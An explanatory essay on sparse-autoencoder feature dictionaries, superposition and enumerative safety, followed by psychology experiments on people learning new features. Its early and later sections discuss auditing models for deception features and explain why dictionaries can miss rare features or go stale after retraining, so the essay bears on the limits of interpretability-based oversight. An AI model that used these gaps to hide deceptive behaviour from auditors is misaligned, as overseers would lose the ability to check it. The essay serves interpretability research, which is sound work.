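# Whether neural networks can form new basic features, and whether a feature dictionary can be complete

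## What counts as a new feature and as a complete dictionary

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that an automatic training process sets. Nobody writes down what the trained network computes between input and output, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of this research looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses as units in its later processing, such as a curve in an image or a legal term in a text. A feature dictionary is a list of these features. Researchers want to know whether such a list can ever be complete. The answer depends partly on whether learning can give a network new features or only reweights and recombines the ones it already has.

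Completeness matters mostly because of safety. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted a way to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. They reasoned that "this model will never deliberately deceive" is a claim about everything the model can do, and that an auditor could check it against a full list of features. They called this hope enumerative safety. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe it as an "ambitious dream" of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously.

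As Elhage and colleagues point out, the auditor would need to check that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, meaning the chains of connected features that produce particular behaviours. Finding an entry labelled "deception" would not be enough to fail the model, because a model that predicts novels and news reports has to represent lying somehow. The claim being checked covers all deception features, so a single missing entry defeats it, however good the other million entries are. *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by Olah (2023), who co-wrote the superposition paper, calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

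### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list (the layer's activations) and passes it on. If a layer has 512 units, every input produces 512 activations, which can be treated as a single point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables, and a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables hold. Nobody can explore the activation space point by point, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting it into N independent features would leave N things to understand instead of on the order of exp(N).

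The single units, or neurons, would be the convenient place to look for features. They mostly disappoint. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that each concept in a model like Claude spreads over many neurons and that each neuron takes part in many concepts. So researchers usually look for directions instead. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in activation space, and the amount of a feature present in an activation is the dot product of the two, that is, how far the activation reaches along the arrow. (A neuron is then the special case of an arrow along one axis.)

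If features needed directions at right angles to one another, a layer with 512 dimensions could hold 512 of them and no more. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks hold more than that by letting the directions overlap. Whether superposition is really what makes neurons look so mixed is in dispute, but the geometry is worth having either way, and a small case shows most of it. Put three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

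d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. Suppose an input contains the d₁ feature at strength 1 and neither of the others. The activation is (1, 0), and reading it along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are interference. They do no harm here because a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0.

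If the d₁ and d₂ features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. After the ReLU, both features come out at half their true strength. If all three features are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is the same activation as for an input with no features.

So the arrangement helps only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two or more occur together on about three inputs in ten thousand, which is rare enough for a network to tolerate. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three.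 When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more of them. They also calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, so the three features together use both available dimensions. Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. These results are solid for networks whose features the experimenters built in, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that nobody knows how much of this carries over to real networks.

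### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If a layer does store its features this way, someone who wants the list has to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network trained on the activations of the one under study. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a long list of strengths,

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

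and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here W is a table of weights, b and c are fixed offsets, and each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The right-hand term penalizes the total of the strengths fᵢ, with a weight λ that the experimenter sets. A latent is one entry in the dictionary, a strength fᵢ together with its direction dᵢ. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples.

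The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The triangle's three arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the result. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the activation (1, 0). The first has a penalty of 1 and the second 2.5, so training favors the first, which is correct if features are sparse. But when all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), and the penalty is lowest when all three strengths are zero. An SAE with exactly the right three directions would therefore miss all three features and still have a reconstruction error of zero.

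Some SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Others keep a strength only if it exceeds a threshold. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as versions of one optimisation problem.

A latent is the product of a fitting procedure and may not match a feature the network uses. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, note that people often prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already stands for several different ideas. They add that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are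 a handy description after the fact. The answer affects what completeness means, because there is a true list for a dictionary to match only if networks are made of features. If features are only a description, a dictionary can at most be good enough for some purpose.

Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty weight and found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no kink in the curve to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one, but wanted many more experiments.

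### What could be new about a feature

A new feature cannot be a new dimension, because the design of a network fixes the width of each layer before training starts. A layer of 512 units has the same 512-dimensional space throughout training, and that space contains every possible direction from the start. Even with random weights, each direction v already carries some function of the input, v · x(s), where x(s) is the layer's activation on input s, though this function is normally a meaningless blend.

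Learning can change which function of the input a direction computes and how later layers use the result. A direction that carried a jumble of pixel brightnesses might come to carry "there is a curve here", and a later layer might start using it to find wheels. It also doesn't matter which direction carries the feature. *Softmax Linear Units* explains that where only linear operations surround a layer, one can multiply its activations by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the next step, and get the same outputs from different activations.

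A network can gain features without gaining dimensions, because superposition lets it represent more features than it has dimensions. Adding a feature this way shifts the existing ones. Two features at right angles in a plane have to move to 120 degrees apart to fit a third with equal spacing, so a dictionary fitted beforehand would lack the new direction and have the old ones wrong. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network that represented five features in two dimensions, arranged as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four shifted away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

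Even if a direction comes to carry a function it did not carry before, that function may be only a new arrangement of old features. Psychologists debated this issue in the 1990s. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut proposed that people who learn categories create visual features that are not derivable from the ones they already have. Hummel and Kellman (1998) replied in a short commentary, *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, that "not derivable" could mean three things.

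A "new" feature might mean one that can't be computed from the old ones. Hummel and Kellman call this absurd, because anything the visual system detects must result from a finite set of operations on early visual signals. The same goes for neural networks, since each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. Under this definition, no network could form a new feature, and a list of the input's pixels or words would count as a complete dictionary, though it would be useless to an auditor.

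Less drastically, it might mean that the new feature is not a weighted sum of old ones. The standard example is XOR, "one or the other but not both". Suppose two features, a and b, are each either 0 or 1. For a weighted sum to signal XOR, the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both be above some threshold, and the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must not. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two, whatever the weights. Adding one unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), solves the problem. It is on only when both features are, so a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals XOR. Hummel and Kellman thought feature creation in this sense would be "interesting, but not earth-shattering", since ordinary multilayer networks do it all the time.

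The candidate they cared about was the abstract invariant, which can be computed from the old features but not defined in terms of them. Their example was squareness. They argued that no combination of activated points on the retina defines a square, because a pattern the eye has never received may also be a square, and because most properties of any given pattern, such as its position and size, are irrelevant to whether it is a square. To their knowledge, nobody had shown how a visual system discovers such invariants.

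The argument as stated seems a bit too strong. A retina with finitely many receptors has finitely many patterns of on and off, so a long enough "this pattern or that pattern or …" would pick out every possible square. A weaker point about generalisation still holds. A learner who has seen a few hundred squares and then recognises new ones in new places has something better than a list of the patterns seen so far. Experiments can test whether people and networks generalise in this way.

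That leaves two of the three senses, nonlinear combination and invariance. Nonlinear combination is easier to test, but its literal definition is also easy to satisfy. Hummel and Kellman count even a weighted sum followed by a threshold, and an untrained network with random weights contains many of those. A meaningful test compares the network before and after learning, to see whether it now treats as a unit some combination that it used to treat as separate parts.

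As Olah explains, a researcher can find a property in a layer before the network has formed a feature for it. In an image-recognition network, one layer might have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and the next layer might detect dog heads. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some property. It will predict "dog head" quite accurately from the earlier layer because the ingredients are all there, even though the network has not yet combined them. Dog head becomes a feature of its own where a layer computes it and later steps use the result as one thing.

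### Four ways for a dictionary to be complete

The most common measure of a dictionary is its reconstruction error, and the simplest meaning of "complete" is that this error is close to zero. No dictionary of a sizeable network has an error that low, and Cunningham and colleagues say that theirs fail to capture all the information in a layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that predicted much of the error with a linear function of the original activation, which suggests that the dictionaries miss some structure and not just noise.

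A low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE has found the network's true features. An SAE with two latents for every neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values, can reconstruct every activation perfectly while revealing nothing beyond the neurons themselves. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution, because so many latents are active at once, but it does not rule out all solutions of this kind. Tang and colleagues assume that features are sparse directions, which is the case most favourable to SAEs, and prove that some dictionaries still reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering a single true feature. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a dictionary made ever larger and sparser ends up with one latent for each data point, which merely copies the data.

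An auditor would care more about coverage, the share of the concepts a network demonstrably represents that have their own latent. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between how accurately a latent's label describes what it fires on and how likely an important feature is to have a latent at all. Researchers often check the first, but a dictionary can do very well on it and badly on the second.

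Sharkey and colleagues write in their review that, more often than not, no small set of latents exists for the concept a researcher wants. For example, SAEs trained on general text mostly lack good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. Such gaps may come from narrow training data or too small a dictionary. The network may also not divide things into the same concepts as the researcher, in which case the dictionary is working as it should. However much effort researchers make, they can measure coverage only over concepts somebody has thought to test, yet part of the appeal of a complete dictionary was that it would reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

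A dictionary can also be called complete if it is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. This can be tested by replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much worse it performs. A perfect reconstruction leaves behaviour unchanged, but an imperfect one can too, if its errors lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

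Cunningham and colleagues ran this test on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its perplexity (roughly, how many equally likely next words the model is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40. The review reports a much larger attempt, a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. These are big losses, but an auditor could miss an important feature even if the loss were tiny, because the measure is an average. Suppose a missing feature is active on one word in a million, and that without it the model's error on those words doubles. The average error then rises by about one part in a million, which no one would notice. The auditor may be looking for just such a rare feature.

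Another question is how long a dictionary stays valid, and on which inputs. Elhage and colleagues held that useful claims about safety need accounts that also apply to inputs unlike the training data. Olah's reason is that machine learning normally deals in averages over a familiar range of inputs, whereas "this model will never manipulate us" is a claim about the worst case on unfamiliar ones. SAEs are poorly suited to this because the latents they find depend on the text used to fit them. In the refusal example, the network was the same for both kinds of SAE and the feature was present in it, but giving that feature a latent did too little to improve the fit on general text.

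More and better data might reduce the problem of new inputs. Further training is a worse problem, because it changes the network while the dictionary's encoder and directions stay fixed. If learning only changes how much weight the network gives existing features, the old entries remain valid, and the auditor has to re-examine how the network uses them. But if learning creates new features, the old dictionary has no entries for them. They might show up as extra reconstruction error or as a familiar latent firing in unexpected contexts. They might also leave no visible sign, since the dictionary can reconstruct a new direction quite well from a combination of old latents.

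## People who learn to see two parts as one

Psychologists were looking for new features in people long before researchers fitted feature dictionaries to language models, and they had to rely mostly on behaviour. Many of their experiments concern unitization, which means learning to process parts that occur together as a single feature. If people do this, a complete list of someone's features becomes incomplete once they learn a new one, even though their eyes still send the same kinds of signal.

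Much of the theory comes from Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut's *The development of features in object concepts* (1998), which was published with commentaries, many of them critical. They too treat a feature as a unit of processing, which the person need not be aware of. In their account, a property becomes such a unit when it helps someone tell members of one category from members of another. They distinguish this from feature weighting, in which people only learn to attend more to a feature they already have. Goldstone's *Perceptual Learning* (1998) likewise lists attention weighting and unitization as separate mechanisms.

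### Primitives that are too coarse or too fine

Schyns and colleagues call learning "fixed-space" when a person's existing features are enough to represent a new category. For example, someone who already has the features "white" and "square" can learn the category of white squares by combining them. Learning is "flexible-space" when the existing features are not enough and the person has to add a new one.

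Whether people learn a new feature or a new combination of known features depends on the categories they already know. Suppose two groups both know a category whose members share a part x. The first group also knows a category with x joined to a second part, y, while the second group knows a category with y alone. Both groups then meet a category with x, y and a third part, z, joined together. The second group can describe it as "x with y", a combination they have not used yet. The first group already uses that description for another category, so they need a new feature for z.

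(Rodet and Schyns ran this experiment, but the 1998 article's account of the result is puzzling. If the theory is right, the first group should be the one that can tell xy objects from xyz objects. The article reports that only the second group could, and counts this as confirmation. It may be a slip of wording, but it makes the result hard to use.)

A defender of the fixed vocabulary can reply that people start out with enough primitives to describe anything they will ever meet. Schyns and colleagues answer that such primitives pose a problem whether they are large or small. If they are fairly large shapes, the vocabulary cannot represent any structure that is neither a primitive nor a combination of primitives. Biederman's theory of object recognition, for example, has 36 geometric elements, and Fisher's model of letter recognition builds a capital A from two diagonal bars and a horizontal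 one. Bars suit letters because the modeller chose them for letters, but they are poorly suited to telling one ellipse from another.

The primitives might instead be tiny, like pixels. Combinations of pixels can represent any image, but no single pixel shows a regularity such as symmetry, so the learner still has to discover it. That takes many examples, because the space of possible images grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, as an activation space does, and a learner with no helpful bias needs data from much of that space. Schyns and colleagues present this as a practical obstacle and accept that learning from pixels is possible in principle.

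Some of the commentaries dispute both halves of the dilemma. Edelman warns against trusting intuitions about which detectors are too clumsy for a task. Overlapping circular detectors can support extremely fine judgments of whether two lines are aligned, even though they look poorly suited to straight lines. Edelman also cites a network that recovered a two-dimensional family of human heads from about a thousand raw measurements. Latimer points out that whether symmetry can be derived from a description of the parts depends on what the description includes. For example, a list of the strokes in a letter is enough to tell whether the letter is symmetrical only if it also gives their positions.

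Edelman's network seems to me to help Schyns and colleagues as much as it hurts them.

The model learned from category information which variations mattered, and so built its own features between pixels and heads. Dorffner, like Hummel and Kellman, notes that ordinary layered networks create features in this sense, so the open question is whether people do too.

### The Martian cells

Rodet and Schyns (1994), in *Learning Features of Representation in Conceptual Context*, showed French university students pictures of invented "Martian cells", grey discs with dark blobs inside. Certain blobs marked a cell's category, and the rest were random distractors. In the first experiment, 12 students saw cells with blob a and cells with blob b joined to blob c. Another 12 saw cells with a joined to b and cells with c. Both groups saw the same three blobs, but grouped differently.

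The students then outlined the parts of new cells with a computer mouse. When a cell contained all three blobs joined together, the first group tended to divide them into a and bc, and the second group into ab and c. Students also tended not to outline a blob on its own if they had seen it only as half of a pair. This is surprising because the joined blobs always met at a dip in the outline, where people normally divide a shape. Still, outlining shows what people think is worth marking, which may differ from what they see.

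The second experiment used categories instead of outlines. Twenty students learned a category X, whose cells contain a blob x, and a category XY, whose cells contain x joined to y. Half learned X first and half learned XY first. Both groups did about equally well on new cells, with 97% and 94% correct on X and 81% each on XY. When a cell contained x and y separately, students who had learned X first tended to call it XY, while those who had learned XY first tended to call it X.

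That fits the idea that the second group had a single feature for the joined pair, which the separated blobs did not trigger. But the groups were small and the difference was only just significant (t = 2.23, p < .05). The students who learned XY first may instead have answered X simply because x was the only thing in the cell they had learned to look for. They had never had to recognise y by itself, and they mostly ignored it when Rodet and Schyns later asked them to outline parts.

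Schyns and Rodet (1997), in *Categorization creates functional features*, dealt with this by adding a third category, Y, whose cells contain y alone. One group learned the categories in the order X, Y, XY and the other in the order XY, X, Y. Everyone reliably classified ordinary cells from all three categories, so everyone could see both blobs and had a use for both. But when a cell contained x and y apart, the group that had started with the single blobs classified it as XY, while the group that had started with the pair classified it as X or Y.

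Schyns and Rodet also ran network simulations, which suggested a vocabulary of {x, y} for the first group and {xy, x, y} for the second. The first group recognises an XY cell by finding two features, and the second by finding one. Both vocabularies give the same answers on X, Y and XY cells, so the difference showed only on a kind of cell that neither group had seen in training. A system's performance on familiar inputs may therefore not reveal which features it uses.

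A person with only the features x and y could also produce the second group's answers, by using the rule "x touching y". That rule excludes cells with the blobs apart, and it needs only a relation between two old features, not a new feature for the pair. Braisby and Franks, who draw on Fodor's argument that learning cannot add expressive power, explain the effect of order in roughly this way. They argue that learning the single blobs first encourages people to treat XY as a combination of things they know, and that learning the pair first does not. On this view, the order changes how people combine a fixed set of features.

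Schyns and colleagues suggest a way to tell these accounts apart. If people recognise the pair through its parts, x and y, seeing the pair should activate both, and a priming test (which measures whether one stimulus speeds up the response to a related one) should detect that activation. If the pair is a single unit, its parts may show no priming. They describe the logic of the test but give no results.

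### Responses too fast for separate parts

*Unitization during category learning* (Goldstone, 2000) provides different evidence, based on speed, from five experiments in which people learned to categorize objects with several components. One task required checking only a single component, while another required taking account of five together. The five-component task became much easier with practice. The single-component task did not, and neither did five-component tasks whose components could not fuse into a unit. General improvement, such as getting used to the response keys, should have helped in all of these tasks. The benefit of practice also depended on the order and number of the components, and on whether they touched or were close together.

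Getting faster is not enough to prove unitization, since people might simply get faster at checking each part. So the last experiment compared their speed with a limit. Suppose that people detect the five components separately and simultaneously, and that the detection times are independent. If F(t) is the probability of having detected any given component by time t, the probability of having detected all five is

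F(t)⁵

Someone who needs all five parts has to wait until the slowest one is detected. When each part has a 50% chance of having been detected, the chance that all five have been is only about 3%. When each has a 90% chance, the chance for all five is still only 59%.

A response time also includes the time needed to press a key, which people do once, not five times. Applying the formula to whole response times would in effect include the slowest of five key presses, making the limit too easy to beat. Goldstone therefore used a Fourier transform to separate the parts of the response times. (The distribution of a sum of two independent times is the convolution of their distributions, and the Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so one part can be divided out.) After prolonged practice, people responded faster than is possible in models where the components are perceived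 independently.

This is good evidence against five independent detectors but weaker evidence for a single unit, because the detection times may not be independent. If attention varies from trial to trial, all five times will rise and fall together, and the chance of having detected every part by time t can be as high as F(t). Detecting one part might also speed up the detection of its neighbours, although five detectors that speed each other up enough become hard to distinguish from one detector for the whole.

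Research on visual search had already led to a similar idea. In Fisher's model, an A is normally harder to find among Ws, which share its two diagonal bars, than among Ms, which share nothing with it. Long training makes even the hard searches much faster. According to Schyns and colleagues, Czerwinski, Lightfoot and Shiffrin proposed in 1992 that trained searchers had combined the simpler features into new ones and no longer had to compare letters bar by bar. This explanation assumes that vision starts with bars, and these researchers acknowledged they could only hope that was true of their stimuli.

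The categories a person has learned can also determine which parts they come to see as one. Pevtzow and Goldstone taught people to categorize stick figures made of six lines. Each version of the task used a different set of three adjoining lines as the clue to the category. Afterwards, people were faster to confirm that a figure contained a given set of three lines if that set had been their clue. Everyone had looked at the same kind of figure, so the shape of the figures alone can't explain the difference.

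Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence about features. In work reported in 2002, Baker, Behrmann and Olson trained monkeys to distinguish baton-shaped objects by the combination of their top and bottom ends, and recorded from inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Neurons there distinguished trained batons better than untrained ones. Part of the gain came from sharper selectivity for the individual ends, and part from selectivity for particular combinations, beyond the sum of the two ends' separate effects. Training thus seems to have improved the monkeys' representation of the parts and also added some representation of the wholes.

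### A missing feature and a feature with weight zero

The main objection to all the behavioural evidence is one that Schyns and colleagues raise themselves. In behaviour, a feature that does not exist looks exactly like a feature that exists and has an attentional weight of zero. Suppose a person's response to a stimulus s depends on a weighted sum of features,

w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

If learning creates a feature g with weight w, the sum gains a term w·g(s). The sum gains the same term if g already existed with weight zero and learning raises its weight to w. The two learners respond identically to every stimulus, both before and after learning.

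It is also plausible that people have features they don't use. Brooks describes experiments in which doctors and medical students looked at photographs of patients with clearly visible signs of disease. Both groups reported 15% to 30% more of the signs when someone suggested the correct diagnosis, and their diagnoses were 20% more accurate when someone described the signs to them. The doctors presumably knew these signs well and still overlooked some of them. So when a person doesn't report a feature or act on it, that is poor evidence that the person lacks it.

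Schyns and colleagues reply that the evidence has to be indirect. They take the fixed-vocabulary view to imply that learning changes how much each feature counts but not how people perceptually analyse an object. In the Martian cells experiment, x and y were each useful to both groups, so on that view both groups should have analysed an XY cell as x plus y, but the two groups analysed it differently. Schyns and colleagues add that a weighting theory whose features are not specified in advance can fit any result, because its proponents can always add another feature and adjust its weight.

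The reply works against a theory that allows only x and y, with no relation such as touching, but not against one that also includes xy from the start. Suppose everybody begins with x, y and xy, all at weight zero, and raises a weight only when the current weights fail to separate the categories. People who learn the pair first will raise the weight of xy, then x, then y. They will classify a cell with the blobs apart as X or Y, because xy is absent. People who learn the single blobs first will raise x and y, and leave xy at zero because x and y together already identify XY cells. They will classify the same cell as XY. A learner of this kind reproduces the whole pattern without creating any features.

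The remaining argument is about plausibility. The experimenters made up the blobs' arbitrary shapes, so a mind with a ready-made feature for this pair would presumably need one for every other pair. Schyns and colleagues calculate that a silhouette with 20 bumps can be parsed in 380 ways, even if only contiguous segments count. Such numbers don't persuade Palmeri. Psychologists once dismissed theories in which people store every example they meet, because they thought memory could not hold so much, but those theories later became some of the most successful in the field. Palmeri adds that a simple mechanism working on a huge set of features may be more plausible than a clever mechanism for building a small set, particularly when nobody has specified how the clever mechanism works.

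French and Weaver accept that the experiments show people learning new features, but doubt that adults often need to. An adult English speaker already has all the phonemes needed for thousands of unfamiliar English words, and may also have the visual features needed for most new objects. Researchers had to invent Martian cells, which suggests that it is hard to take adults beyond the features they already have. Adults who do lack the right features, such as English speakers starting to learn the tones of Mandarin, learn slowly and often painfully.

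In *Ways of featuring in object categorization* (1998), their response to the commentaries, Schyns and colleagues reject the assumption that a new feature must be a combination of simpler ones. They argue that experience can imprint a whole shape directly, and that people can later split it into parts if another category requires it. This would fit the group that learned the pair first, which had xy as a feature before it had any reason to separate x from y. But Schyns and colleagues concede that no computational model of the time was as flexible as their theory required.

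The weight-zero problem is much less severe for a neural network, because researchers can check whether any direction in an early version of the network already carries xy and whether later layers use it. If a feature is defined as something the system uses, an ignored xy is not a feature, and raising its weight from zero gives the network a new one. Whether the network already carried xy without using it still matters for a dictionary, because one fitted before the change might already have a latent for it.

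### Statistics that favour parts or wholes

Schyns and colleagues emphasise categories and feedback. Perruchet and Vinter object that people could then not discover a category and its features by themselves. They propose that people pick out fragments more or less at random, and that fragments which recur grow stronger in memory while the others fade. People need no teacher for this, because fragments that match the real structure of the material recur more often.

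Thibaut's *The Abstraction of Relevant Features by Children and Adults* describes an experiment that fits this idea quite well. Adults circled the important parts of an unfamiliar outline. Some saw the outline alone, and others saw it with five variants in which every part had a slightly different shape. No one told them which parts mattered. Adults who saw the outline alone circled four small parts only twice in total, while those who also saw the variants circled them 40 times. From the variants, adults could see where one part ended and the next began. Four-year-olds did not benefit and circled those four parts less often when they saw the variants.

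The psychologists Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths turned the role of statistics into a mathematical model. It treats each object as a sum of features plus noise:

X = ZA + noise

Each row of X lists the measurements of one object, such as its pixel values. Z is a table of zeros and ones that records which objects have which features, and A records what each feature looks like. The learner sees only X and has to infer Z and A, including the number of features. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular Z and A is proportional to how well they reproduce the objects, multiplied by their prior probability.

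The prior for Z is the Indian buffet process, named after diners who choose from an endless buffet. The first object takes a random number of features, α on average. The nth object takes each existing feature with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier objects that have it, and then adds some new features, α/n on average. When N objects have arrived, each feature that m of them share contributes a factor of

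α (N − m)! (m − 1)! / N!

to the prior probability of the table. If two features belong to exactly the same objects, the result is also divided by 2.

For example, suppose that α = 1 and that four of eight objects contain both x and y, while the other four contain neither. A single feature xy has a factor of 1/280. Separate features x and y have a factor of 1/280 each, and multiplying these together and dividing by 2 gives 1/156,800. Both descriptions reproduce the objects perfectly, but the prior favours the single feature by 560 to 1.

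If the parts vary independently, so that two objects contain both, two only x, two only y and two neither, separate features x and y again have factors of 1/280 each, or 1/78,400 together. Describing every object as a whole takes three features (xy, x alone and y alone) with factors of 1/56 each, or 1/175,616 together. The prior probability of the separate features is now a little over twice as high, and with 16 objects in the same proportions it is about 36 times as high. Correspondingly, Austerweil and Griffiths found that people who had seen parts mix freely were more willing to accept new combinations of them than people who had seen the parts only in fixed groups. A sparse autoencoder may likewise merge two features that usually occur together into one latent.

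The model alone does not explain the results with the Martian cells. Under the Indian buffet process, the order of the objects does not affect the probability of the final table, so a perfect Bayesian learner who had seen the same cells would infer the same features whichever category came first. But people learned different features depending on which category they saw first. To reproduce this effect, the model needs a learner that commits to features as it goes and tends not to revise them.

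The weight-zero problem also arises here, because the Indian buffet process is the limit of a model with a fixed number of features as that number goes to infinity, and the unused features are columns of zeros in Z. The probabilities are the same whether we say that the learner creates a feature or that it starts to use one of infinitely many that already existed. Under either description, no finite list of features is final, because the expected number grows without limit, though ever more slowly. With α = 1, it is about 7.5 after a thousand objects and 14.4 after a million. That growth is built into the prior, however, and people's choices between parts and wholes do not show that the number of features they use grows in the same way.

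## People who learn to separate two dimensions

People can also learn to do the opposite of unitization, which psychologists call differentiation. Someone who used to see two properties as one learns to attend to either of them alone. *Categorization training increases the perceptual separability of novel dimensions* (Soto and Ashby, 2015) cites evidence that colour experts are better than other people at attending to a single aspect of a colour. If learning can do this, a list of someone's features may need two entries where it used to have one.

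### Integral and separable dimensions

Most people easily sort squares by size while ignoring how bright they are. They find it much harder to sort patches of colour by brightness while ignoring saturation, which is how vivid or washed-out a colour looks. Psychologists call size and brightness separable dimensions, and brightness and saturation integral ones. People see an integral pair as one property, such as colour, that varies in two ways.

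Researchers can use similarity judgments to distinguish separable dimensions from integral ones. Suppose two objects differ by x on one dimension and by y on the other. If the dimensions are separable, people's judgments of the overall difference tend to follow the sum, |x| + |y|. If they are integral, the judgments are closer to the straight-line distance, √(x² + y²).

The choice of axes affects the sum of the differences but not the straight-line distance. If two objects differ by 1 on each dimension, the sum is 2 and the straight-line distance is 1.41. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees so that one runs from the first object to the second, the objects differ by 1.41 on that axis and by 0 on the other. The straight-line distance is still 1.41, but the sum has also become 1.41. So when sums fit people's judgments, particular axes must matter to those people. When straight-line distances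 fit, the judgments give no reason to prefer brightness and saturation to any other pair of axes through the same colours.

A common alternative is the Garner filtering task, in which people sort objects by one dimension as fast as they can. The other dimension stays constant in some blocks of trials and varies in others. If people are slower or less accurate when it varies, they are failing to ignore it.

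Dimensions can be integral to different degrees. Soto and Ashby describe an experiment by Foard and Kemler Nelson in which practice at sorting colours carried over to new colours if people had sorted by brightness or by saturation, but not if they had sorted by a 45-degree mixture of the two. People therefore seem able to partly separate brightness from saturation before any experimental training.

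### Better discrimination along an existing dimension

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, tested whether learning categories changes how well people can tell things apart. People learned to categorize objects, such as squares that varied in size and brightness, when only one of the two dimensions determined the category. They then judged whether two objects were the same or different. Goldstone used their answers to calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity that corrects for any general tendency to answer "same" or "different".

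After training, people were more sensitive to differences between objects from different categories, especially near the category boundary. In one case they became less sensitive to the irrelevant dimension, with separable dimensions but not with integral ones. Sensitivity on the relevant dimension never fell, even for two objects in the same category. When the dimensions were brightness and saturation, training improved sensitivity to both, but more to the relevant one. *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions* reports a similar result for objects that differed in shape or direction of motion, with a gain on the relevant dimension and no loss on the other.

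Part of Goldstone's effect probably had little to do with the particular objects people trained on. Goldstone's comparison group received no training, and practice with any fine distinctions may teach people to look for small differences. In *The Effect of Category Learning on the Representation of Shape*, Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2003) gave their comparison group an equal amount of training on other shapes, and the other groups' overall advantage nearly vanished.

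A sharper sense of size may be only feature weighting, with size counting for more than before. Differentiation would mean that people had to isolate the two dimensions before they could weight them. Goldstone took the extra gain on the relevant colour dimension as a hint that this had happened. But people can already tell brightness from saturation to some extent, so they may only have sharpened dimensions they had.

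### Dimensions made from faces

A better test needs dimensions that nobody has any reason to know. Goldstone and Steyvers (2001), in *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, made some by blending photographs. Take four faces, A, B, C and D. Blend A with B in some proportion, blend C with D in another, and mix the two results equally:

face(a, c) = ½[(1 − a)A + aB] + ½[(1 − c)C + cD]

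Changing *a* makes the face less like A and more like B, and changing *c* makes it less like C and more like D. People learned to categorize these faces by one dimension and then learned new categories.

People did unexpectedly well when the dimensions swapped roles. If learning only shifted attention, they should have done worst in this case, because they would have been attending to the dimension that no longer mattered and ignoring the one that now did. Goldstone and Steyvers suggested that people had learned to isolate one dimension from the other, and that this helped them use whichever dimension they needed next.

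They then tested the idea with sixteen faces that lay on a circle in the space of a and c. A straight line through the middle of the circle divided the faces into two categories. After people had learned these categories, the experimenters rotated the line by 90 degrees for some people and 45 degrees for others. People learned the new categories better after the 90-degree rotation.

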